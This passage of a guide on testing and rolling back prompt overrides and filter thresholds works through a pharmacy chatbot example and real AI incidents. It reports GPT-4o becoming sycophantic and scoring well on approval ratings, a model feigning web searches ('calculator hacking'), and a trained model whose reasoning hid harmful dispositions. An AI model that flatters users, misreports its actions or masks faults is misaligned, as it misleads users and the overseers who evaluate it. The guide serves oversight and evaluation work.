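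xAI kept the promise to publish only in part. The sentence about offending people did not appear in the history of its published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI releases a new prompt, and called the manual process "clearly not adequate". In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, while finding no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But in September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, although the company had updated six other projects there in August and September. xAI edited Grok's prompt three times in one week of July 2025, so it is hard to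 believe that ten months went by without a single edit. More likely, the public copy is out of date.

### Releasing a change in stages

Review and barriers do little about a change that everyone approved but that turns out badly. Operators guard against this with a staged release, where they give the change to a small share of users first and decide in advance what would make them stop.

The pharmacy could apply the threshold of 0.75 to a random 5% of customers for three days. It should select customers at random, not individual questions, because otherwise a customer who gets a refusal could ask again and get an answer. The chain estimates that this group will receive about 40 refusals a day. If it receives only 15, somebody has probably entered the wrong threshold.

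In those three days the group would ask about 257 questions that score between 0.60 and 0.75, few enough for pharmacists to read them all. About two will be harmful if the chain's figures are right, and about 26 if it has badly misjudged its customers and one in ten is harmful. Stopping the release at eight harmful questions would almost never halt a sound change and would almost certainly catch an error of that size. Barrow's other condition, a question about poisoning somebody else, should be enough on its own to stop the release.

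This stage is too short to show whether the true share is one in 120, as the chain expects, or one in 50, Barrow's limit. Distinguishing the two takes about 1,200 questions, of which 10 would be harmful at the lower share and 24 at the higher. If pharmacists reverse the change when they find 16 harmful ones, they will by chance reverse a good change about 5% of the time and keep a bad one about 3% of the time.

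Collecting 1,200 questions from 5% of customers would take two weeks, during which the old filter would needlessly refuse about 22,600 harmless questions from the other customers. The delay isn't justified, because at one in 50 the change's benefits and harms roughly balance by Barrow's own weighting, so running it for a few more days would do little net harm. The chain should use the small stage to catch gross mistakes, then release the change to everyone and let the pharmacists finish their count on the full traffic, which supplies 1,200 such questions in less than a day.

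### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree. The update was a retrained model rather than an override, but it went through more testing than most overrides get. Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, using prepared questions, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

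OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than these impressions and released the update.

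The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just added those ratings to the model's training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

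OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, and all of them had it by Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a first stage limited to 1% of them would have reached about five million people. A slower release would have limited the damage, but it might not have revealed the flattery any sooner. The A/B test was already a small first stage, and the update passed it. To stop the release, OpenAI needed either a stop condition that measured flattery or a rule that let the testers' doubts delay a launch.

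A week after the release, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems of behavior or personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is qualitative. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little.

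The commitment to block on qualitative evidence matters most, since a test for sycophancy will catch a repeat of the previous failure but may miss a different one. However, experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI did not report how often this happens, so its account doesn't let anyone estimate how many good updates the commitment would block. A milder rule may suit the pharmacy better: any pharmacist who reads the test answers can hold a release until somebody replies to the objection in writing.

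### A rollback that works on the day

OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours because the company moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. A prompt or a threshold is quicker to restore, but the old one may no longer work. For example, if an operator rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn the model version that the old prompt was written for.

Restoring an entire old configuration can also do harm. Suppose the chain discovers a problem with the threshold in December and restores a complete snapshot from October. Refusals return to normal, but the prompt loses the new syrup strength, and the assistant again tells parents to give twice the right dose. In Grok's July failure, too, old text came back without anyone intending it. Before a full rollback, staff should list every change made since the snapshot and decide which to keep. Reversing only the faulty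 change is often safer.

The only way to find such problems beforehand is to practice rolling back. Every few months, the app team could restore an earlier configuration on a test copy of the assistant, time the restoration, and ask the copy the fixed set of medication questions. Whoever is on duty at night should practice at least once, since they may have to roll back a change alone.

Staff should also know in advance when to roll back and when to switch the system off. NIST's *Manage*, part of the guidance for its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that organizations regularly review the thresholds at which they would bypass or deactivate a system. It also recommends backup systems and criteria for putting a repaired component back into use. The pharmacy's backup is a page with a pharmacist's telephone number.

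### Reviewing an emergency edit afterwards

People who make an emergency edit are guessing at the cause, and their first guess can be wrong. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the wording before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night fix. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced that the system message used at launch had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". Anyone comparing the two prompts would have found this explanation convincing.

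OpenAI later confirmed that the cause was the retrained model, not the old phrase, which other observers reported had been in the prompt for much longer. The prompt edit was still worth making because it reduced the harm while the rollback was under way. But if OpenAI had stopped at the first explanation, it might have left the faulty model in place and relied on the edited prompt to mask the fault.

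NIST's guidance calls for organizations to document and review any incident that leads them to bypass or deactivate an AI system, to look for root causes, and to preserve material that investigators may need, but it sets no deadline. A review within five working days seems reasonable for an operator the size of the pharmacy. Someone other than the edit's author should lead the review, which should end in a decision to keep, replace or remove the edit.

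An expiry date helps enforce the deadline, but it can be dangerous in an emergency. If the block on syrup questions lapses after five days because nobody held the review, the assistant goes back to giving double doses. So while a temporary loosening can expire at the deadline, an edit that makes the system more cautious should stay in force, and an alarm should go to Barrow and then to Barrow's manager.

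### How much approval is too much?

Each of these steps takes time, and research on software teams suggests that one kind of approval has very little benefit. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that is now part of Google, began surveying software professionals in 2014. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports on the first four years of surveys, which drew more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations.

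Respondents described how their team got changes approved. They also estimated how often the team released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from a failure, and what share of its changes caused a failure that needed fixing (the change failure rate). Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board did worse on the first three measures, and their change failure rate was no lower. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, did better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no difference.

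The survey can't show that the boards caused the delays. Companies with fragile systems may set up boards because their changes used to fail, and those boards might be preventing failures and still look useless. DORA recruited volunteers, largely through mailing lists, social media and colleagues who passed the survey on, and they estimated their own teams' results. Someone who resents the approval board may remember the delays better than the failures it prevented.

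The failure rate is also harder to measure for AI overrides. DORA counted changes that degraded a service badly enough to need a fix, and most such failures in ordinary software are hard to miss. But a prompt that makes an assistant slightly too agreeable may go unnoticed and never be counted, so the failure rate a team reports for its prompt edits could be too low.

Even so, the finding is a good argument against sending every prompt edit to a monthly committee. An outside board usually knows less than the author about whether a change will work, so it can add little besides delay. Barrow is also outside the app team, but reviews changes for harm rather than engineering. Barrow could review only the changes that might injure someone, and a colleague of the author could review the rest, with both expected to answer within a working day. The approval chain should also include a deputy. While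 the threshold change waits for approval, the old filter refuses about 1,700 harmless questions a day.

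## Measuring whether the override helped

Suppose the pharmacy chain has raised the threshold to 0.75 for all its customers. In the first full week, the filter refuses about 5,700 questions instead of 17,600, and calls to the pharmacists' telephone line fall from 3,000 to 2,600. Staff can attribute the drop in refusals to the change because they can test any question against both thresholds. The drop in calls is harder to explain, since a wave of colds may have ended that week and left customers with less to ask about.

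To find out, the chain has to estimate the counterfactual, which is the number of calls it would have received that week with the old filter. A retailer that keeps its software's original forecasts already has the equivalent number and can use subtraction to calculate forecast value added, but an operator has to estimate the number.

### Keeping some users on the old configuration

The most reliable way to measure an override's effect is to keep a holdback group, a random share of users who stay on the old configuration after everyone else has moved. Colds and news reports affect both groups alike, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the override is very likely the cause. If the held-back customers make 14 calls per 1,000 questions that week and the others make 13, the chain would have received about 2,800 calls without the change. The new threshold therefore accounts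 for only half of the fall from 3,000 to 2,600.

One week is too short to establish this. If the held-back group is 5% of customers, it makes about 140 calls a week, and that number varies by about 12 by chance. The chain would need 11 to 12 weeks to detect such a small difference reliably, during which the old filter would needlessly refuse about 7,000 of the group's questions. With a group of 20%, the chain would have an answer in three and a half weeks, about two months sooner, but the filter would needlessly refuse about 8,000 questions.

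Pinterest tests its filter thresholds on random groups of users. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company removed content that a classifier scored at 0.70 or higher for one category. A language model then labeled samples of what each group had seen. The category made up 3.61% of views in the control group and 2.91% in the filtered group, a fall of about a fifth.

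Pinterest also estimates the same share from the classifier's scores, without new labels. This estimate fell by 27%. In a second category, the score-based estimate fell by 36%, while the label-based one fell by 23.5%. Xu and colleagues regard the two measures as agreeing, since both showed significant reductions and chance could explain the gap. But a filter removes what its own classifier scores highly, so a measure based on those scores may overstate the filter's effect. Labels from another source are a safer check.

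Another Pinterest experiment changed only the icon on a menu, which should not affect what people see. The labels showed 3.44% in one group and 3.31% in the other, a difference well within chance. A test like this is worth running before an operator trusts its comparisons, because a large difference would mean something is wrong with the groups or the labels.

Some overrides rule out a holdback group. When the drug company doubled the strength of its syrup, the pharmacy could not have left 5% of parents with the wrong dose just to have a comparison. The groups can also affect each other. If people who want dangerous answers tell each other what gets through, some customers in the holdback group will change how they ask. A random comparison can also mislead if it uses a poor measure, as OpenAI found when its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o counted users' approval.

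### Replaying stored requests

An operator can also run stored requests through both configurations and compare the answers. No user has to receive the worse version, and thousands of comparisons may take only an hour.

OpenAI has tested how well replaying past conversations predicts a model's behavior after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way. They tested new models rather than overrides, but an operator can replay conversations with a new prompt in the same way.

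In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehavior that both methods measured. Across all 20 kinds, replay was right 84% of the time. Its typical predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

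The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in live use, but for some misbehaviors they differed widely, so most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one. Any operator can run this check. If the pharmacy replays last week's questions through last week's settings and gets a different refusal rate, it should fix the replay before testing anything new.

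Predicting that no rate would change was about as accurate overall as replay, because many rates barely changed between models. Most overrides are also small, so an operator should compare two replays with each other rather than a replay with live results. Errors that affect both replays equally then cancel out.

Both replays should also run at the same time, because rented models drift. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records AI agents' work, does not promise exact replay of them for this reason, and its documentation calls rerunning a prompt a month later "a new experiment". If the pharmacy compares today's answers under the new prompt with answers stored in October, the difference will also reflect any changes the supplier made in between.

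Replay works worst for agents, because their actions change what they see next. If the new prompt makes the pharmacy's assistant check stock at a different branch, the stored conversation has no figure for that branch. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, treats recorded results as invalid once the new version takes a path the old one didn't, and requires a small live release to confirm any improvement. Some teams have a program simulate the missing results. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a customer-service team could run 100 such conversations in under ten minutes and caught several faults before release. But the tools that changed records were also simulated, so the tests couldn't show delays or damage to real records.

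Stored requests are also an incomplete sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a log lacks the requests users never submitted because the old system was slow, and the work that staff diverted elsewhere. For the pharmacy, the missing requests include questions from parents who stopped using the assistant after several refusals. If the looser filter brings those parents back, replay will miss both the benefit to them and any new harm.

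### Removing one element at a time

The best way to find which part of a long edit caused the damage is an ablation, a replay with one line of the prompt removed.

However, the result depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose one line tells the assistant to keep answers short and another tells it to leave out anything the customer didn't ask about. Each may be harmless alone, but together they may make the assistant leave out a warning about combining two medicines. An engineer who suspects such an interaction should test the prompt with both lines, with neither, and with each one alone.

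Testing many lines also produces false alarms. Suppose a prompt has 40 lines that make no difference. If the team tests the effect of removing each one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about two will appear to matter. The team should retest those two on new questions before acting.

### Comparing before and after

If an operator has no holdback group and can't replay the outcome it cares about, it may have only the figures from before and after the change. These are weak evidence because behavior varies a lot regardless of the change. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehavior varied more from week to week under one OpenAI model than between models. They add that changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the variation. A good change log would have let them check this.

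A before-and-after comparison is much stronger when it includes a group that the change didn't affect. Suppose the chain had loosened the filter only on the children's medicines page, and weekly complaints about that page fell from 80 to 50 while complaints about the other pages fell from 100 to 90. If the children's page had followed the same 10% decline, its complaints would have fallen to 72 without the change, so the change accounts for about 22 of the 30 fewer complaints.

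This comparison assumes that complaints about the two sets of pages would have moved together without the filter change. The chain can check whether they did in earlier months, but a wave of childhood flu could still affect complaints about only one set. The change could also affect the comparison group, for example if people who were refused on the sleeping-pill page learned to ask from the children's page.

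Staggering the release gives every group its own "before" period. *Hotspotters Project*, the plan for a Dutch trial of care for patients with problems in several areas of life, gives each group a control period of two to eight months before the care begins, so the researchers can see how much patients' use of care falls without it. The pharmacy could release a change to its regions in random order, a week apart. If complaints fall in each region just after its own release date, a national event is an unlikely cause.

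### Why a patch often seems to work after a bad week

Suppose the assistant receives 100 complaints in an average week. One week it receives 120, somebody edits the prompt, and the next week it receives 100. Complaints have fallen 17%, but if the bad week was only chance, they would have fallen just as much without the edit.

An unusually bad result is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. This effect is called regression to the mean. If complaints arrive independently and average 100 a week, a week with 120 or more happens once or twice a year, and there is a 97% chance that the next week will be better. Teams edit prompts mostly after bad weeks, so many useless edits will appear to work.

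Doctors face the same problem with patients who are often in hospital. *Implementation Science Workshop* explains that the patients who use the most care in one year will probably use less the next, even without help. One American program gave intensive support to patients who had been in hospital at least twice in six months. In a randomized trial of 800 such patients, the program had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, according to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. Without a comparison group, evaluators could have credited the program with any improvement.

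The pharmacy can estimate regression to the mean from its own history. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods when nobody intervened. Staff could list every past week with at least 115 complaints and no edit, and calculate how much complaints fell the week after. If they typically fell by 14%, a fall of 17% after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit helped. It also helps to use the average of several weeks before the edit as the baseline, instead of only the worst week. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, on trials of pain treatment, similarly suggests measuring patients repeatedly before treatment starts, since people often enroll during a flare-up.

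Some bad weeks have a cause other than chance. If a supplier's update has broken something, complaints will stay at 120 until someone fixes it, so a fall to 100 would be good evidence for the fix. A history of similar weeks can't rule out a faulty update, but replaying the same questions on the system as it was before and after the update might.

### How long must nothing go wrong?

Serious incidents are so rare that a period without one often doesn't show that an override worked. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. Staff add a line to the prompt to prevent these answers, then see none in the next 50,000 conversations. If the line had no effect, they would expect one dangerous answer on average, and the probability of seeing none would be e⁻¹, or about 37%.

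In 150,000 conversations the staff would expect three incidents, and the probability of seeing none falls to e⁻³, about 5%. Only at that point does an absence of incidents count as evidence by the usual standard. Drug researchers call the general version the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if a side effect has not appeared in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. For 50,000 conversations without an incident, the limit is 6 per 100,000, three times the rate that first worried the staff.

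The pharmacy's traffic would supply 150,000 conversations in five or six days. A small operator with 2,000 a week would need nearly a year and a half to collect that many. The calculation also assumes that staff notice every incident. If they notice only half, they need 300,000 conversations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a claim that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

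The starting rate is usually uncertain too. If the figure of 2 per 100,000 comes from four incidents in 200,000 conversations, the true rate could easily be as low as 0.5. At that rate, 150,000 conversations would pass without an incident nearly half the time, even if the line had no effect. The absence of incidents is also a poor test of partial success. If a line halved the rate from 2 to 1, at least one incident would still occur in 150,000 conversations 78% of the time, and someone might wrongly discard the line.

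Replaying ordinary conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For the rarest and worst failures, staff have to write requests designed to trigger them and count how often the system fails with and without the override. This shows whether the override works on those requests, but not how often real users send similar ones.

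### How many harmful requests to label

The chain estimates that its filter catches 90% of harmful questions at the old threshold and 85% at the new one. To check this by comparing two independent groups of customers, the number of harmful questions that pharmacists must find in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 harmful questions per group. Because 1% of questions are harmful, pharmacists would have to read about 68,000 random questions per group to find that many.

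Reviewers can read far fewer questions if they sample more of those that a classifier scores as risky, then correct the estimates for the uneven sampling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that this method found Pinterest 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. At that rate, finding 680 harmful questions would take about 6,000 to 11,000 labels instead of 68,000, although the correction makes the estimates less precise, so the real saving is smaller.

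Staff make the correction by counting each harmful question as representing all the similar ones that nobody read. The example below uses the chain's estimates from before the change.

| Classifier score | Questions that week | Questions read | Harmful ones found | Each one stands for | Estimated harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 5,660 | 500 | 150 | 11.3 | 1,698 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 11,980 | 500 | 4 | 24.0 | 96 |
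| Below 0.60 | 182,360 | 2,000 | 2 | 91.2 | 182 |
| All | 200,000 | 3,000 | 156 | | 1,976 |

Of the questions the pharmacists read, 5.2% were harmful, but the corrected estimate is just under 1%, close to the true share. The old threshold would catch 1,794 of the estimated 1,976 harmful questions (91%), and the new one would catch 86%.

Those two percentages are much less certain than they look because they depend on the harmful questions that the filter misses. Those questions have low scores by definition, and the pharmacists found only two. The estimate for the old threshold would be 87% if they had found three and 95% if they had found one. Sampling by score therefore works very well for counting harmful questions but is much less useful for finding the ones that the same classifier misses. The chain could use a second model to score the questions that got through, then read more of those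 with high risk scores. Every question should still have some chance of selection, as at Pinterest, in case both models miss the same kind of harmful question.

Labeling errors matter more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are harmless. After the pharmacy's change, about 300 of the 194,000 questions that pass the filter each week are harmful. A language model that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless questions would flag about 194 of them, so a pharmacist has to check what it flags.

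### Why paired replay needs fewer cases

The figure of 680 applies to two separate groups, which differ by chance in how hard their questions are to classify. If the chain runs the same harmful questions through both versions, that source of error disappears. Most questions get the same result from both versions, so only those with different results matter for the comparison.

Suppose the chain retrains its filter, and the new version misses 7% of harmful questions that the old one caught but catches 2% that the old one missed, so detection falls by five percentage points. Detecting that drop takes about 280 harmful questions if each is run through both versions, compared with 1,360 in two separate groups. If the chain only raises the threshold, about 160 are enough, because no question can go from missed to caught.

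Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar benefit when comparing language models. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately had to differ by about 11 percentage points before the gap was significant. When Wang compared the models problem by problem, 8 points were enough. Because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, averaging many attempts at each problem reduced the necessary gap further, to between 2 and 4 points.

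Small differences are hard to establish. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven comparisons in which two models scored within two points of each other. In six, none of four statistical tests could distinguish the gap from chance, and in the seventh the tests gave conflicting results.

Pairing also reduces the error from an imperfect grader. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's biases cancel if it makes the same mistakes on both versions, unless the change is entirely of a kind the grader can't detect. Kaplan also recommends first comparing a model with itself to see how large a difference chance alone produces. The pharmacy can do this by running its questions twice through the old configuration. If 3% of the answers change from acceptable to unacceptable or back, a new prompt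 that changes 4% may have had almost no effect.

### Prompt edits that help one task and hurt another

Even a large, well-paired test can mislead if it reports only one overall score. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small language models on three kinds of task, with 30 cases of each: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about form. Commey tried a baseline prompt and four additions that many developers would consider improvements. The "generic rules" were a list added to the user's message, while the "compatible guidance" was worded to avoid conflicting with any task's requirements. The table shows how many answers out of 30 passed every check.

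| Model and task | Baseline | Short reminder to follow instructions | Generic rules | Full "improved" system prompt | Compatible guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
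| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules cut Qwen's score on documents from 26 to 9 and raised its score on extraction from 4 to 22. Its total over the three tasks barely changed, from 50 to 48 out of 90, so anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the rules made no difference. The total is even more misleading for the full system prompt, because it rose to 65 while the score on documents fell by 10.

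The same edit also affected the two models differently. The rules that made Qwen's answers from documents much worse left Llama's about as good as before. Llama's rise from 19 to 22 could easily be chance. An operator that switches models can't assume its old edits will still work.

The models were old and had about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the ones most operators now use. Commey ran each case once and wrote both the prompts and the tests. The automatic checks on documents looked for citation marks and expected words, not whether each claim was true. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often prompt edits backfire in current products. But the fall from 26 to 9 is too big to be chance, and it shows that a sensible-looking edit can seriously harm performance on a task its author wasn't thinking about.

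A test with thirty cases would miss most smaller losses. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference. That range is about right for two separate groups when nearly all answers pass, as with a fall from 95% to 90%. For a fall from 50% to 45%, the formula above gives about 1,560 per version.

The pharmacy should therefore keep separate scores for questions about doses, side effects, mixing medicines and overdose. It should also list every answer that was right under the old version and is wrong under the new one. A pharmacist who reads the list may find that the errors all concern the same medicine. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such errors "negative flips" and note that they occur even when a new model is clearly better on average. On one of their two sets of programming problems,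 the new model in each update failed between 10 and 17 problems that the older model had solved.

### The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints

Anthropic took about six weeks to explain the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code, which came from two overrides and a bug in a third change.

| Change | In force | Why Anthropic didn't catch it | What led to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed a slight loss of intelligence, which the company accepted | Customers said they would rather wait |
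| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | An investigation of more than a week |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | The tests were too narrow | Ablations on a broader set of tests |

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the program. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, hid the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the version that customers had. Besides making the model forgetful, the bug made the program resend material that it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that customers were reaching their usage limits too fast.

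A holdback group would have been most useful for the effort setting. If a random tenth of users had stayed on high effort, Anthropic could have compared how often each group finished a task, corrected the model or gave up. Instead, it had complaints from users who chose to write in. Most users kept the new default, but that was only weak evidence that they liked it.

Reducing how long a model reasons can also expose faults that the reasoning had hidden. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got worse as the harmful share grew. An operator should therefore test an override at each level of reasoning effort that its users can select.

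Anthropic added the length limits to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, and released both on the same day. A before-and-after comparison of users' experience would therefore have mixed their effects. Engineers separated them through ablation, running each model with and without the limits, and found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because Anthropic did not report how many questions the evaluation contained, how much the scores vary by chance, or how many other evaluations showed no drop. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations of a harmless line, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant drop. Finding the drop with two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both models answered the same questions. A real three-point drop is also easy to miss, which may be why weeks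 of earlier testing found nothing. Detecting it takes about 1,300 questions if 15% of answers change between versions.

Removing the line was still the right decision. Its only benefit was shorter answers, and it might have been making a programming tool worse at programming. An operator needs much less evidence to undo a recent edit with a small benefit than to make a risky new one.

Users tried to measure the decline themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without reading it first. This is better evidence than complaints because it counts what the program did, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and users may have been giving Claude different work in the later period. Another user wrote a script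 to counteract the length instructions, which the user said were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The improvement that user reported is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation, because it is one person's impression without a comparison.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will apply edits meant for one model only to that model, and more of its staff will use the version that customers have. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. These controls address the length limits well, but they would do less about the effort setting, where the company misjudged what users wanted.

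### Reaching a verdict

The reviewer should end with one of four verdicts, based on the effect that the author predicted and the range of effects that fit the results, usually a 95% confidence interval. In the examples, the author predicted that calls to pharmacists would fall by 10%.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example of a range |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | The whole range is an improvement, and no harm has passed its limit | Calls fell by between 4% and 12% |
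| No detectable effect | The range includes zero but not the predicted effect | Between a 3% fall and a 2% rise |
| Hurt | The whole range is a worsening, or a harm has passed its limit | Calls rose by between 1% and 9% |
| Cannot be assessed | The range includes both zero and the predicted effect, or there was no fair comparison | Between a 15% fall and a 12% rise |

People often confuse "no detectable effect" with "cannot be assessed". If a careful test finds almost no effect, that is a good reason to remove the override, because each one left in place makes the next harder to test. When the test was too small to detect an effect, the result is a reason to run a better test. Small operators will probably have to write "cannot be assessed" often, and they should not treat it as a failure by the override's author, or authors will start claiming successes they can't support.

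For the threshold on every page, Barrow counted one extra miss as equal to 50 wrongful refusals. Suppose the pharmacists read 1,200 of the questions that score between 0.60 and 0.75 and find 11 harmful ones. That implies about 110 extra misses a week, with a plausible range from 55 to 197. By Barrow's weighting, 197 misses are as bad as 9,850 wrongful refusals. The change avoids almost 11,800, so the verdict is "helped". With a weight of 100, the same evidence would be inconclusive, because 197 misses would outweigh the refusals avoided but 55 would not.

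The override's author must choose the measure and the review date before release. Otherwise someone can look at calls, complaints, ratings and length of visit, and report whichever improved. Repeated checks can also mislead. If a manager tests a useless override every week for ten weeks and stops at the first significant result, the risk of wrongly concluding that it had an effect rises from 5% to about 19%. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results they would check them against, but they disclose that the predictions included an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

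Limits on harm are an exception to the review schedule, and staff should check them every day. If pharmacists find an answer that would help someone poison another person, Barrow should reverse the change that afternoon, even if the review is three weeks away.

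## Using incident databases to check and improve overrides

The pharmacy chain can learn from its own traffic what an override did to its customers, but not which failures other operators have had. Two public collections of such failures are the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Neither tracks whether a fix worked, so operators must record that themselves.

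### What the databases record

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public document. Editors then decide whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. Editors group all the documents about one event under one incident number. They write a title and a short description, choose a date, and tag the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. If a later event involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm, they can record it as a "variant" of the earlier one.

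The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. Another model writes each event's summary and tags from three of its articles. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days. Many fixes take longer, so articles about them are likely to end up as a separate event.

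The OECD has also designed a standard form for reporting incidents, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and can be submitted by users, victims, regulators and employees of the company concerned. The OECD planned to accept these forms through its monitor, but according to its overview, that process is still in development.

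An operator that wants to learn from someone else's override would look for the following details.

| Detail | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | OECD reporting form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | Product or model name | No field | Optional |
| What the operator did about it | Attached response, if there is one | No field | Optional |
| Date of the fix | Optional editor's note | No field | No field |
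| Whether the fix worked | No field | No field | No field |
| How to reproduce the failure | No field | No field | Optional |

A summary or an attached article may still mention a fix, but users can't reliably search for one. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Nene, 2025) proposes new fields that would help record severity, causes and harms, but not fixes.

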